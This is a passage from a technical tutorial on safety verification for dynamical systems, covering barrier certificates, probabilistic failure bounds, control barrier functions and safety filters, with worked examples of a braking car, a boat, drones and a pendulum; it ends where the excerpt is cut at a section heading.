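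Prajna and Jadbabaie's hybrid example shows the difference. It has three variables and a controller that switches on when one of them, x₁, grows too large. They wanted to prove that |x₁| never exceeds 5 for any disturbance up to 1 in size. With the strong condition, they could prove safety only for disturbances up to 0.005. They then kept the same functions but required only that Ḃ ≤ −λB for some polynomial λ, which lets B rise while it is negative but limits the rate of increase to zero as B approaches 0. This proved safety for disturbances up to 0.625, and a new search for B with λ held fixed raised the limit to 1. Because this inequality limits B near the boundary as well as on it, the error in the printed theorem does not affect the result. The room satisfies the same inequality with λ = 0.1, since Ḃ = −0.1·B − 0.5.

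### Does every safe system have a certificate?

A failed search for a certificate does not show that a system is unsafe. It would be useful to know at least that every safe system has one.

Every safe system with finitely many states has a barrier certificate. Let B = 0 at every state reachable from the initial states and B = 1 at all others. No step leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one, so B never rises, and if the system is safe, every failure state has B = 1. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) gives an example with four states and the steps 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4, where the system starts in state 1 and fails in state 4. Because B cannot rise along a step, B₄ ≤ B₂ ≤ B₁, but a certificate must be higher at the failure state than at the start, so none exists. The dual of the linear program that searches for a certificate yields the path 1→2→4 to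 failure. If the step between 2 and 4 is reversed, a certificate exists.

The function that jumps from 0 to 1 does not work for continuous systems, because there B must be differentiable. Prajna and Rantzer prove that a safe continuous system has a certificate if the sets are closed and bounded and some function strictly decreases along every trajectory in the region. The second condition excludes any region with a resting point or a closed loop, because no function can strictly decrease there. The condition is not necessary, since the spring and the elliptical system have certificates without meeting it. Prajna and Rantzer also show that one can sometimes cut a neighbourhood of the resting point out of the region and apply the theorem to the rest.

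Maghenem and Sanfelice found a safe system that has no certificate of the kind described so far. In polar coordinates, the state turns around the origin at constant speed while its radius grows at the rate ṙ = r²·sin²(1/r). The rate is zero on the circles r = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, which shrink towards the origin. Between two neighbouring circles, the state spirals away from the inner one towards the outer one. The system starts at the origin, and every other point counts as failure. It is safe because a state at the origin stays there.

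Suppose a continuous B never increases along trajectories. Then B is constant on each circle, and its value there is no larger than on the next circle inward. Continuing inward to the origin, B on every circle is at most B at the origin, which is at most 0. This is a contradiction, because the circles consist of failure states, where B must be positive. The contradiction does not arise if B may also depend on time. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that, under mild conditions on the dynamics, a system is safe exactly when a time-varying certificate exists. Their proof builds the certificate from the states that the system can reach within a given time, but certificates were meant to avoid computing those states.

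The system in the counterexample is safe only if nothing disturbs it, because any push moves the state off the origin and into failure. Maghenem and Sanfelice cite an earlier theorem for systems that remain safe under all sufficiently small pushes. If the dynamics are smooth, the constraint set is bounded and the initial and failure sets do not touch, such a system always has a certificate that is strictly decreasing on its boundary. Engineers have little use for a system without any margin, so for them the harder problem is finding a certificate with a manageable formula.

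### Bounding the probability of failure

Some disturbances have no useful upper limit. A gust strong enough to overturn a drone is possible on any day, so every flight would count as unsafe in a worst-case analysis. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2004) adapted the method to random systems, where a certificate proves an upper bound on the probability of failure.

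The version for systems that move in steps is the simplest. Let B be a function with

- B ≥ 0 at every state,
- B ≥ 1 at every failure state,
- B ≤ γ at every initial state,
- an expected value after the next step of at most B + c, at every state that is not a failure.

Suppose a nonnegative function B of the state is at most γ at the start and at least 1 at every failure state, and from any other state its expected value rises by at most c ≥ 0 in one step. Then the probability of failure within T steps is at most γ + cT. To prove this, suppose the system freezes at the moment it fails. The expected value of B after T steps is still at most γ + cT. Since B is at least 1 in the runs that have failed and at least 0 in the others, this expected value is at least the probability of failure.

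A robot drives down the middle of an aisle with a wall 1 m away on each side. At each step its sideways position x shifts by a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1 mm, and nothing corrects the drift. The barrier function is B = x², with x in metres, so B is 1 at the walls. If the robot starts within 3 cm of the centre line, B starts at 0.0009 or less, so γ = 0.001 is large enough. The expected value of B grows by 0.001² per step, so c = 0.000001. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of hitting a wall is at most 0.001 + 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.011, or 1.1%.

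This bound is extremely loose for errors with a bell-shaped distribution. The drift after 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the wall is about ten standard deviations away. But the bound uses only the mean and standard deviation of the errors, so it must also hold for a robot that nearly always moves exactly as intended and jumps a metre sideways once in a million steps. That robot's errors have the same standard deviation, and if it starts on the centre line, it hits a wall within 10,000 steps with a probability of almost exactly 1%.

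The bound weakens as time passes, and after a million steps it exceeds 1 and is useless. If c = 0, the bound stays at γ for any number of steps, because B is then a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. A gambler's money is also a supermartingale if no bet favours the gambler. Whatever the betting strategy, a gambler who starts with 1 euro and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 euros. Similarly, a system that starts with B ≤ γ has at most probability γ of ever reaching B ≥ 1.

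An engineer can also fix an acceptable probability of failure, p, and use the bound to look for the starting states that meet it. *Safety of stochastic systems* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) studies this property under the name p-safety and compares the starting states that exceed p to the hazards listed in a risk assessment.

A reach-avoid supermartingale proves that a system will probably reach a target before it fails. As before, B must be non-negative, at least 1 on failure and at most γ at the start. But instead of being allowed to rise slightly, the expected value of B must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step until the system reaches the target or B reaches 1. Since B starts at no more than γ and cannot go below 0, this takes at most γ/ε steps on average, so the process ends with probability 1. The probability that it ends with B ≥ 1 is at most γ, so the system reaches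 the target without failing first with a probability of at least 1 − γ.

For example, suppose a drone in a gusty wind hovers 2 m from its landing pad, with a fence 10 m from the pad. Each second it moves 1 m towards the pad with probability 2/3 and 1 m away with probability 1/3. At distance n, let B = 1.5ⁿ/1.5¹⁰, which is 1 at the fence and 0.039 at the start. The expected value of B after one step is (2/3)/1.5 + (1/3)·1.5 = 0.944 times its present value. The expected decrease in B per step is smallest at n = 1, where it is about 0.0014. The drone therefore lands without touching the fence with a probability of at least 96.1%, and its flight lasts at most about 27 seconds on average. The true probability is 99.7%. Replacing 1.5 with a number closer to 2 tightens the bound on the probability but loosens the bound on the time, because B then falls more slowly.

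### Finding a certificate and checking one

These proofs hold regardless of how B was found. Physical insight was enough to find it for the spring. For harder systems, tools such as *PRoTECT* and FOSSIL search for polynomials or train neural networks. *PRoTECT* (2024) describes FOSSIL's method as counterexample-guided. One part of the program proposes a function, another looks for states that violate the conditions, and each violation informs the next proposal. The search can be long and unreliable, but other people can test the resulting formula.

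Prajna's thesis prints a complete example for the weakening spring with p = 1:

B = −13 + 7x₁² + 16x₂² − 6x₁²x₂² − (7/6)x₁⁴ − 3x₁x₂³ + 12x₁x₂ − 4x₁³x₂.

Few people would guess this function, and its derivative has eleven terms of mixed sign. Prajna therefore also prints a matrix that shows the derivative can never be positive. With w = x₁ − x₁²x₂/2 − x₁³/3, the matrix amounts to

−Ḃ = 12(w + 5x₂/4)² + (5/4)x₂² + 3(x₂² + x₁x₂/2)² + (21/4)x₁²x₂².

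Anyone can check that the two sides agree by multiplying them out, and a sum of squares is never negative. The conditions on the two sets also hold, because B is at most about −0.36 on the starting disc and at least about 0.28 on the failure disc.

The extra matrix matters because, as Prajna notes, even verifying a given certificate is hard in general. Prajna adds that deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. A finder who supplies the squares along with B has done the hard part of the checker's work. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI similarly separate the verifier from the system that produces the proof.

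Confirming all the conditions proves safety only for the model, which may not match the real system. If a motor that adds energy replaced the spring's friction, say ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1x₂, the same B would have Ḃ = +0.2x₂² and the oscillations would grow past 2. The original calculation would not reveal this because it uses only the original equations. The theorems also cover only trajectories that remain in the region where the conditions hold. If Ḃ ≤ 0 has been checked only for speeds up to 5, a trajectory that exceeds this speed has no guarantee, even if it later slows down.

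The initial and unsafe sets are assumptions as well. The spring's certificate applies to a weight that starts in the unit disc, but a knock that starts it from its rest position at speed 4 carries it to about 2.19, beyond the limit of 2. Someone also has to decide that x₁ ≥ 2 includes every failure that matters, because the proof cannot reveal a kind of failure that was left out.

The arithmetic needs closer checking when a computer has found the function. Optimisation software works with rounded numbers, so a derivative that should be at most 0 may be slightly positive at some states. Prajna's printed coefficients are whole numbers and fractions, so a reader can check the identity exactly. In a probabilistic certificate, small errors add up over time. If the robot's true c were 0.000002 instead of 0.000001, the bound over 10,000 steps would be 2.1% instead of 1.1%.

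## Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe under one controller, so changing the controller requires a new proof. A control barrier function, or CBF, gives a condition on the input at each state. Any well-behaved controller that meets this condition keeps the system in the safe set, so an engineer can switch to another such controller without repeating the proof.

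### The definition

Let S be the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, for some differentiable function h. Then h is a CBF if, at every state in a region that contains S, at least one admissible input u satisfies

ḣ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The function α is class K, meaning that it is increasing and equals zero at zero, and it sets how fast h may fall. Engineers often choose a constant times h, which makes the condition ḣ ≥ −αh, where α is now a number with the unit "per second". On the edge of S, where h = 0, the condition reduces to the boundary test ḣ ≥ 0. Inside S, h may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the state nears the edge. Substituting B = −h and writing λ for α gives Ḃ ≤ −λB, the inequality that Prajna and Jadbabaie used for systems with a fixed controller.

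In the earlier boat example, now with no current, x is the boat's distance in metres to the right of the centre line, and the channel's edges are at x = ±9. The thruster directly sets the boat's sideways speed u, up to 1 m/s in either direction. The function h = 81 − x² is zero at both edges, and ḣ = −2xu. With α = 0.5, a boat 3 m right of centre must satisfy u ≤ 6 m/s, which is always true because the thruster can't exceed 1 m/s. At 8.9 m, the boat may move outward at no more than 5 cm/s. At 9 m, it may only stay put or move inward.

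### Why h may fall

The earliest definition of a CBF was stricter. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues describe it as requiring an input with ḣ ≥ 0 at every state in the set. Under such inputs, h can never decrease, so a boat 3 m from the centre line could never move out to 4 m, although the edge is 9 m away.

The strict rule ḣ ≥ 0 is far too restrictive for the car. With h = p − v²/10, the previous calculation gave ḣ = −v(1 + u/5), which is never positive and reaches zero only under full braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s would have to brake as hard as it can even with the wall 500 m away. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) therefore replaced the rule with ḣ ≥ −α(h), which makes S invariant without also making every smaller set {h ≥ c}, with c > 0, invariant. The special case ḣ ≥ −h had already appeared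 in viability theory.

CBFs differ in the same way from control Lyapunov functions, an older tool for bringing a system to a target. A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and at every state some input makes V̇ ≤ −γ(V), where γ is again a class K function. A controller that always picks such an input drives V to zero. For the boat, V = x² with γ(V) = V/10 means that it must keep moving towards the centre line. This keeps the boat off the banks, but it also rules out most other safe motion. The CBF condition doesn't steer the boat towards any particular state, so a boat that satisfies it can move anywhere between the banks.

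The 2016 paper also treats a second kind of barrier function, one that grows without limit at the edge, such as B = 1/h. The corresponding condition, Ḃ ≤ γ/B with a positive constant γ, works out to ḣ ≥ −γh³ and guarantees

h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²),

which is positive at all times. Such a B has no meaning outside the set, so it gives no guidance once an error has pushed the system out. The 2019 survey prefers h for this reason.

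### The proof

Suppose a trajectory satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh at every moment, for a constant α. Multiply h by the growing factor e^(αt). The rate of change of the product is

(ḣ + αh)·e^(αt) ≥ 0,

so the product never falls below its starting value h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

If h(0) ≥ 0, then h(t) ≥ 0 for all later times, so the system never leaves S. With α = 0.5 per second, a car that starts with a margin of h = 40 m still has at least 14.7 m after 2 seconds and 5.4 m after 4 seconds, and this lower bound never reaches zero.

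For a general α, the proof compares h with the solution w of ẇ = −α(w) that starts from the same value, and h stays at or above w. This shows that the state stays in the set if α is Lipschitz. Otherwise w can reach zero in finite time, and the argument may fail. This happens in the earlier example with ẋ = 1 and h = −x³. Inside the set x ≤ 0, ḣ = −3x² = −3h^(2/3), and 3h^(2/3) is an increasing function of h that is zero at zero. The state therefore meets the CBF condition all the way to the edge and then crosses it. No constant α would have allowed this, because near the edge 3h^(2/3) is larger than any fixed multiple of h.

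The main theorem in the 2019 survey excludes such cases by requiring the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. Under this requirement, every Lipschitz controller whose inputs satisfy the condition makes S forward invariant. Konda and colleagues drop the gradient requirement and rely only on the comparison with w. They require that the inequality hold on both sides of the boundary and that no solution of the comparison equation starting at zero become negative.

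A Lipschitz controller that satisfies the barrier condition may not exist even if every state has an input that satisfies it. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, construct a system on a disc of radius √10 whose input enters the dynamics through squares. On the disc's boundary, the inputs that satisfy the condition lie around −1 where x is below 1 and around +1 where x is above 2. Between 1 and 2, inputs in both ranges satisfy it, but a gap always separates the ranges, so any controller that satisfies the condition must jump from one to the other. This cannot happen with one inequality and dynamics of the form f(x) + g(x)u, because the inputs that satisfy the inequality then have no gap between them. For such dynamics, Mestres and Cortés cite a result that choosing the smallest input that satisfies the condition at each state gives a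 Lipschitz controller if the set is bounded and the condition can hold strictly on its boundary.

### The car, and the choice of α

For the moving car with h = p − v²/10, the condition −v(1 + u/5) ≥ −αh rearranges to

u ≤ −5(1 − αh/v).

The car must therefore brake at 5(1 − αh/v) m/s² or harder, and need not brake if this value is zero or negative. The table gives the smallest permitted braking, in m/s², at 20 m/s.

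| Gap | h | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 3.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | 4.4 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three values of α keep the car in the same safe set and require full braking on its edge, but they differ in how early the braking starts. With α = 0.25, gentle braking starts 120 m from the wall. With α = 2, no braking is required until 50 m, and the required braking then rises from zero to the maximum over the last 10 m before the edge. As α grows, the condition approaches the bare boundary test, and the controller approaches one that does not brake until the edge and then brakes at full force. As α shrinks towards zero, the condition approaches the rule ḣ ≥ 0. A driver who brakes only as much as the condition requires approaches the wall ever more slowly and never touches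 it.

Outside the set, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the condition requires h to rise at a rate of at least α|h|. A larger α therefore makes the condition stricter outside the set, although it lets h fall faster inside.

Sometimes no constant α is enough. Under ẋ = −x, for example, a positive x decays towards zero without reaching it. If the set x ≥ 0 is described by h = e^(−1/x) for positive x, then −ḣ/h = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Konda and colleagues show that no Lipschitz function α works for this h either. The problem comes from the choice of h, since h = x describes the same set and satisfies the condition with α = 1. They prove that a Lipschitz α always exists if h is twice differentiable with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, the set is invariant, and the bands of states where h lies between −δ and δ are bounded.

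### Returning from outside

Sensor errors and gusts can push a real system out of its safe set. If the CBF condition also holds in a region around S, the proof above applies with a negative h(0). The bound h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt) then rises towards zero, so the system returns to S or approaches it. The 2019 survey includes this result in its main theorem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) derives it from a Lyapunov function that is zero inside S and equal to −h outside. With a small persistent disturbance, the system approaches a slightly larger set instead.

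The car's kernel has no such region around it, because no admissible input can make h rise.

A smaller safe set does attract states outside it. Let h = p − 5 − v²/8, which reserves 5 m and assumes the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², although they can deliver 5. Then ḣ = −v(1 + u/4). Suppose a faulty range sensor has let the car get to 50 m at 20 m/s, where h = −5. With α = 0.5, h must rise at 2.5 m/s or faster, which takes at least 4.5 m/s² of braking, within the brakes' limit. Below about 1 m/s the required braking exceeds 5 m/s², so h cannot rise the last half-metre to zero, and a car that has braked only as required stops about 4.5 m from the wall. Without the reserved 5 m, it would have hit the wall at low speed.

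A forward-invariant set does not necessarily attract states outside it. If ẋ = x, the set x ≥ 0 is forward invariant, but a state at −0.01 moves away from it. With h = x, no increasing α satisfies the condition outside the set. Konda and colleagues allow a wider class of functions than class K, and prove that this set is invariant by using one of them, −h, in place of α(h).

### Does every safe set have a CBF?

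The theorem has a converse for bounded sets. If S is closed and bounded, the gradient of h is nonzero on its boundary, and some controller keeps the system in S, then h is a CBF on S. The proof uses m(r), the lowest value of ḣ under that controller among the states where 0 ≤ h ≤ r. This minimum exists because these states form a closed and bounded set. Nagumo's theorem gives m(0) ≥ 0. As r grows, m(r) never increases, and it is continuous at r = 0. There is therefore a continuous increasing function α that starts at zero and is always at least −m(r), and this α satisfies the CBF condition.

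A function that describes an invariant set can fail to be a CBF if the set is unbounded. Mestres and Cortés give the example ẋ = xy + 1, ẏ = −y + u with the half-plane x ≥ 0. On its edge ẋ = 1, so the half-plane is invariant whatever the input. However, h = x is not a CBF. Where x = 1, ḣ = y + 1, which has no lower bound because y can be arbitrarily negative. The input cannot change this because u does not appear in ẋ. The condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) would therefore require α(1) to exceed every number.

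Another function for the same half-plane, x·e^y, is a CBF. With u = 0 its rate of change is e^y, which is always positive. So if one function fails the CBF condition on an unbounded set, another function for the same set may still satisfy it. Mestres and Cortés prove that a safe set has a CBF under several broad conditions, for example when the dynamics, the safe controller and a function describing the set are all polynomials. They leave open whether every safe set has a standard CBF, but they show that every safe set has an extended CBF, which allows a more general α.

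### When the input does not appear

The most natural function for the car, the gap h = p, fails because its derivative, ḣ = −v, does not contain the input. The condition −v ≥ −αp requires the speed to be at most α times the gap. At a gap of 10 m and a speed of 20 m/s with α = 0.5, the condition is false whatever the driver does at that instant. The input appears only in the second derivative, p̈ = −u, so control theorists say that h = p has relative degree two. Most limits on a robot's position also have relative degree two, because motors produce forces and forces change velocities.

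The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. First define a new function from the unsatisfied inequality,

ψ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁p − v.

If ψ stays at or above zero, then ḣ ≥ −α₁h, so p never becomes negative. The input does appear in ψ̇ = −α₁v − u. Requiring ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ gives

u ≤ α₁α₂p − (α₁ + α₂)v,

so the car must brake at (α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂p or harder. For a function of relative degree r, one repeats the step r times. The 2019 survey calls the version with constants an exponential CBF, because engineers can choose the constants by the standard methods for making linear systems decay exponentially.

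The guarantee covers only starting states with both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. The second condition requires α₁ to be at least v/p at the start, so the choice of α₁ depends on the starting state.

In simulations of the walking robot DURUS, constraints of this kind made the foot land on a stepping stone. The foot had to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, and the circles were placed so that any such path ended on the stone. Both constraints had relative degree two because they were constraints on the foot's position.

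### Limits on the input

The higher-order condition can require more braking than the car can deliver. Suppose α₁ and α₂ are both 1 per second, and the car is 30 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s. The state counts as safe because h = 30 and ψ = 10 are both positive, but the condition requires braking at 2·20 − 30 = 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. The car can no longer avoid the wall, because it needs 40 m to stop. At 40 m and the same speed, the condition requires no braking, although the car must brake fully at once to avoid the wall.

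A smaller α₁ avoids this. With α₁ = 0.25, the condition ψ ≥ 0 says that the speed is at most a quarter of the gap, which is the set that the gentle controller kept invariant. The required braking is

v/4 − α₂·(p/4 − v),

and inside the set the second term can only reduce it. The requirement is thus at most v/4, which the brakes can supply at any speed up to 20 m/s. The price is an 80 m gap at 20 m/s, against 40 m for the kernel. At 5 m/s the set requires 20 m, and the car can stop in 2.5 m.

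A car 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s can still stop with 10 m to spare, yet it lies outside this set. Including it requires α₁ ≥ 0.4. With α₁ = 0.4, the car is on the edge of the enlarged set and would have to brake at 0.4·20 = 8 m/s² to stay inside.

A linear function of the gap wastes so much room because the braking needed to follow it grows with speed. For the car, replacing α₁p with √(10p) gives ψ = √(10p) − v, and the set where ψ ≥ 0 is exactly the kernel. The required braking on the edge of this set is 5 m/s² at every speed.

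Whether a function is a CBF therefore depends on the admissible inputs as much as on the dynamics. Xu and colleagues point out that if the input is unlimited and appears in ḣ at every state, every h is a CBF. With unlimited brakes, h = p − v²/1000 would be a CBF for the moving car. It allows a speed of 20 m/s at 40 cm from the wall, where the car would have to brake at 500 m/s².

### The discrete-time condition

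A computer chooses an input, holds it for a short time and then chooses again, so checking the continuous condition only at those instants may not ensure safety. With α = 0.5, a car at 80 m and 20 m/s initially needs no braking. If the computer holds u = 0 for two seconds, the car reaches the edge of the kernel, and after that any further delay in braking makes a crash certain.

For systems that move in steps, the condition refers to the next state:

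h(x at t+1) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x at t), with η between 0 and 1.

*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Sharma and Sivaranjani, 2023) uses this form for a simulated quadcopter. If the condition holds at every step, h after t steps is at least (1 − η)^t times its starting value. When η = 0, h can never decrease, and when η = 1, the next state only has to lie in the set.

The coarse car from the deletion example, now on a longer road, illustrates the condition. Its stopping distances from speeds 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 6 cells, and h is the gap minus the stopping distance. At gap 10 and speed 2, h = 7. After one step, h is 7 if the driver slows down, 5 if the driver keeps the same speed and 2 if the driver speeds up. With η = 0.5, the next h must be at least 3.5, so the driver may slow down or keep the same speed but may not speed up. With η = 1, all three choices are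 allowed.

With a one-second step and η = 0.393 to match α = 0.5, the discrete condition requires the real car to brake at about 1 m/s² at 80 m and 20 m/s, where the continuous condition required no braking. The continuous condition is linear in u for any h, because u enters ḣ only through g(x)u. In discrete time, u appears inside h, and Sharma and Sivaranjani note that keeping a distance from an obstacle then gives a nonconvex constraint, which makes the best input harder to compute. The discrete condition also does not constrain the state between steps.

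### Two constraints at once

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s in a single lane. The car 10 m ahead holds 10 m/s, and the car 10 m behind holds 20 m/s. Our car can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². Let a be the gap in front and b the gap behind. The two functions

h₁ = a − (v − 10)²/10 and h₂ = b − (20 − v)²/10

are both CBFs, for speeds between 10 and 20 m/s. The first keeps enough room to slow down to the speed of the car ahead, and the second enough room to speed up to that of the car behind. Each is now 7.5 m. With α = 0.5, the first condition is −5 − u ≥ −3.75, so the car must brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder. The second is −5 + u ≥ −3.75, so it must accelerate at 1.25 m/s² or harder. No input does both.

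A larger α only delays the conflict. With α = 2, the conditions permit any input now, but the other two cars approach each other at 10 m/s whatever ours does, so after two seconds no room is left. The union of two safe sets is always safe, as shown earlier, but the intersection of these two contains no recoverable state. Our car could escape only by changing lanes, which the model does not include.

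Engineers often merge several functions into one. The plain minimum of h₁ and h₂ is positive exactly where both are, but it has no gradient where they are equal. The smooth minimum

h = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂))

does have one. It lies below the true minimum by at most ln 2/κ, so h ≥ 0 implies that both constraints hold, and a larger κ wastes less of the set. Its rate of change is a weighted average of ḣ₁ and ḣ₂, with more weight on whichever function is smaller.

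For the boat without a current, take the distances to the two banks, h₁ = 9 + x and h₂ = 9 − x. With κ = 1 per metre, the smooth minimum is 8.3 at the centre and reaches zero almost exactly at the banks. It is a valid CBF. With κ = 0.05 it is negative even at the centre, and the set is empty. For the squeezed car, h₁ and h₂ are equal, so each gets half the weight, and

ḣ = ½(−5 − u) + ½(−5 + u) = −5.

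The input has cancelled out. With κ = 1 and α = 0.5, ḣ would have to be at least −3.4, which no input can achieve, so the merged function is not a CBF. Merging replaces two inequalities with one, but it cannot create an input that satisfies both.

A safety condition can also conflict with reaching a target. Mestres and Cortés call a control Lyapunov function and a CBF strictly compatible if, at every safe state except the target, some input satisfies both conditions with a margin. They show that no such pair exists if the failure set has an isolated bounded piece, such as a pillar in the middle of a room. If a drone must always move closer to its landing pad, there is some position behind the pillar where no input both makes progress and avoids the pillar. Ames and colleagues therefore relax the Lyapunov condition and keep the safety condition unchanged.

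### Where the set comes from

If h is a CBF with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, then every boundary state of S has an admissible input with ḣ ≥ 0. This is the test for controlled invariance, so S was already controlled invariant, and if it lies in the constraint set, it is part of the viability kernel. The CBF condition certifies such a set and gives a controller inputs that keep the state in it, but it does not find the set. Trying h = p, or α₁ = α₂ = 1, shows only that those guesses were wrong.

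The 2019 survey proposes constructing h from a fallback policy, a plausible evading manoeuvre such as braking or swerving. It defines h(x) as the smallest margin the system would ever have if it began the manoeuvre at x and continued it indefinitely. Under mild conditions this h is a CBF, and the manoeuvre always satisfies the CBF condition. This h resembles the value function V, but it is computed for one fixed manoeuvre instead of the best possible inputs.

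For the car, the margin is the gap, which is smallest when the car has stopped. Full braking gives h = p − v²/10, which describes the kernel. Braking at 4 m/s² gives p − v²/8. The gentle rule u = −v/4 stops the car after 4v metres, so it gives p − 4v, which describes the set from the higher-order condition with α₁ = 0.25. The driver can still use any input that the condition allows, but a gentle manoeuvre makes the set smaller than necessary. Where no formula gives the margin, a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre from the current state and estimate the gradient of h, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

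## Safety filters over an unverified controller

The CBF condition determines which inputs are safe at each state, but not which of them to apply. A driver, a program tuned for comfort or an unverified neural network may propose the input. A safety filter sits between that controller and the machine, checks each proposed input, and replaces or adjusts any that would take the system out of the safe set.

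*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) proposed a common description of the many filter designs in use. As presented in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), it divides a filter into three parts. The monitor tests whether a proposed input preserves safety, the fallback policy can keep the system in the safe set from any state in it, and the intervention scheme determines what input the machine receives when a proposal fails the test.

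Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that satisfies the constraints forever with the smallest total change to the proposed inputs. Nobody can build this filter when a human driver or a learning program proposes the inputs, because it would need to know every future input in advance. Practical filters work mainly from the current input.

### The quadratic program

A filter built on a CBF applies the input closest to the proposed input u_p among those that satisfy the condition:

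minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −αh.

Minimising a squared distance under linear inequalities is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. With one inequality and no limits on the input, the solution has an explicit formula. Let a = ∇h·g, a vector with one entry per input, and b = ∇h·f + αh. The condition becomes a·u + b ≥ 0, so the permitted inputs fill one side of a flat boundary.

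If u_p is on the permitted side, it is its own closest point. Otherwise the closest permitted input lies on the boundary, at the foot of the perpendicular from u_p. The perpendicular runs along a, so u = u_p + λa for some number λ. Substituting this into a·u + b = 0 gives λ = −(a·u_p + b)/‖a‖². Both cases together are

u = u_p + max(0, −(a·u_p + b)/‖a‖²)·a.

Where a = 0, the input has no effect on ḣ, but the definition of a CBF guarantees b ≥ 0, so the filter leaves the proposed input unchanged.

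For the car, a = −v/5 and b = −v + αh. At 60 m and 20 m/s with α = 0.5, a is −4 and b is −10. If the driver asks to accelerate at 1 m/s², then a·u_p + b = −14, and the filter applies 1 + (14/16)·(−4) = −2.5 m/s², the minimum braking found earlier for this state.

Limits on the input and further safety conditions add inequalities to the program. Some of these programs have no solution, as with the car squeezed between two others.

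### Switching at the edge

A filter built on the value function V passes every input the controller proposes unchanged while V is above a small threshold ε. At or below the threshold, it applies the input that makes V rise fastest. Engineers call this filter least restrictive if ε = 0, because it intervenes only on the boundary of the viability kernel.

The table compares this filter with the CBF filter for a driver who approaches the wall at 20 m/s, pressing neither pedal. The CBF filter uses h = p − v²/10 and α = 0.5. Speeds are in m/s and braking in m/s².

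| Gap | Speed, switching | Braking, switching | Speed, CBF | Braking, CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 m | 20 | 5 | 16.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 m | 14.1 | 5 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 m | 10 | 5 | 7.8 | 3.7 |

The switching filter does nothing until the car is 40 m from the wall, then brakes fully until the car stops at the wall. The CBF filter starts braking at 80 m and never brakes harder than about 3.7 m/s². A driver who presses the accelerator notices the CBF filter sooner, because at 100 m and 20 m/s it allows at most 2.5 m/s² of acceleration.

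The switching filter leaves no room for delay. If the computer checks V every 10 milliseconds, the car can travel 20 cm past the edge before the brakes engage, and it then hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. A positive ε provides a buffer.

Switching can also make the input jump back and forth. In the pendulum simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, the desired input alternated between full torque in each direction for six seconds. A simple switching filter, which used the small safe set of a stabilising controller, kept the pendulum within its limits but flipped the torque rapidly at the edge of that set. A switching filter based on the value function had a larger safe set and flipped the torque less often. The CBF filter changed the torque smoothly, but its safe set was smaller than the value function's.

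### Planning a safe ending

Two other kinds of filter work out how to end safely from the current state while the system runs, so they need neither V nor a formula for h.

A backup filter uses a backup controller and a small backup set that this controller can keep invariant. For the car, these could be full braking and the states in which the car has stopped before the wall. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state over a fixed time and permits only inputs after which the simulated trajectory would still reach the backup set without a failure. *Applied Safety Critical Control* shows that this simulation provides all the information the filter needs. The states from which the backup controller succeeds form a controlled invariant set, which the engineer does not have to write down.

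Like a predictive controller, a predictive filter replans at every step instead of using a manoeuvre fixed in advance. Each plan must respect the constraints and end in a controlled invariant set, called the terminal set. Among such plans, the filter picks the one whose first input is closest to the input proposed by the unverified controller, and applies that first input.

The coarse car from the deletion example shows why this search never fails once it has succeeded. Suppose the car has a gap of 9 cells and a speed of 2, and the driver asks to speed up. Speeding up once and then slowing down three times is safe, because it stops the car with a gap of 1. The filter therefore lets the car speed up, which brings it to a gap of 7 and a speed of 3.

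If the driver now asks to hold this speed, the filter slows the car instead, because every plan that starts by holding speed ends in a crash. The three slowdowns left in the old plan are still available, and a stopped car can remain stopped. Removing the first input of a successful plan and adding one at the end that keeps the car in the terminal set always produces another successful plan.

In the pendulum simulation, a predictive filter with a 20-step horizon changed the desired torque least among the practical filters, and one with a two-step horizon changed it most. The longer horizon enlarged the safe set but required several orders of magnitude more computation than the CBF filter. Wabersich and colleagues also simulated the ideal filter by giving it all the desired torques in advance. It overrode them for the first 1.8 seconds, which put the pendulum in a position from which it could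 follow the rest unchanged.

### Why the guarantee covers any controller

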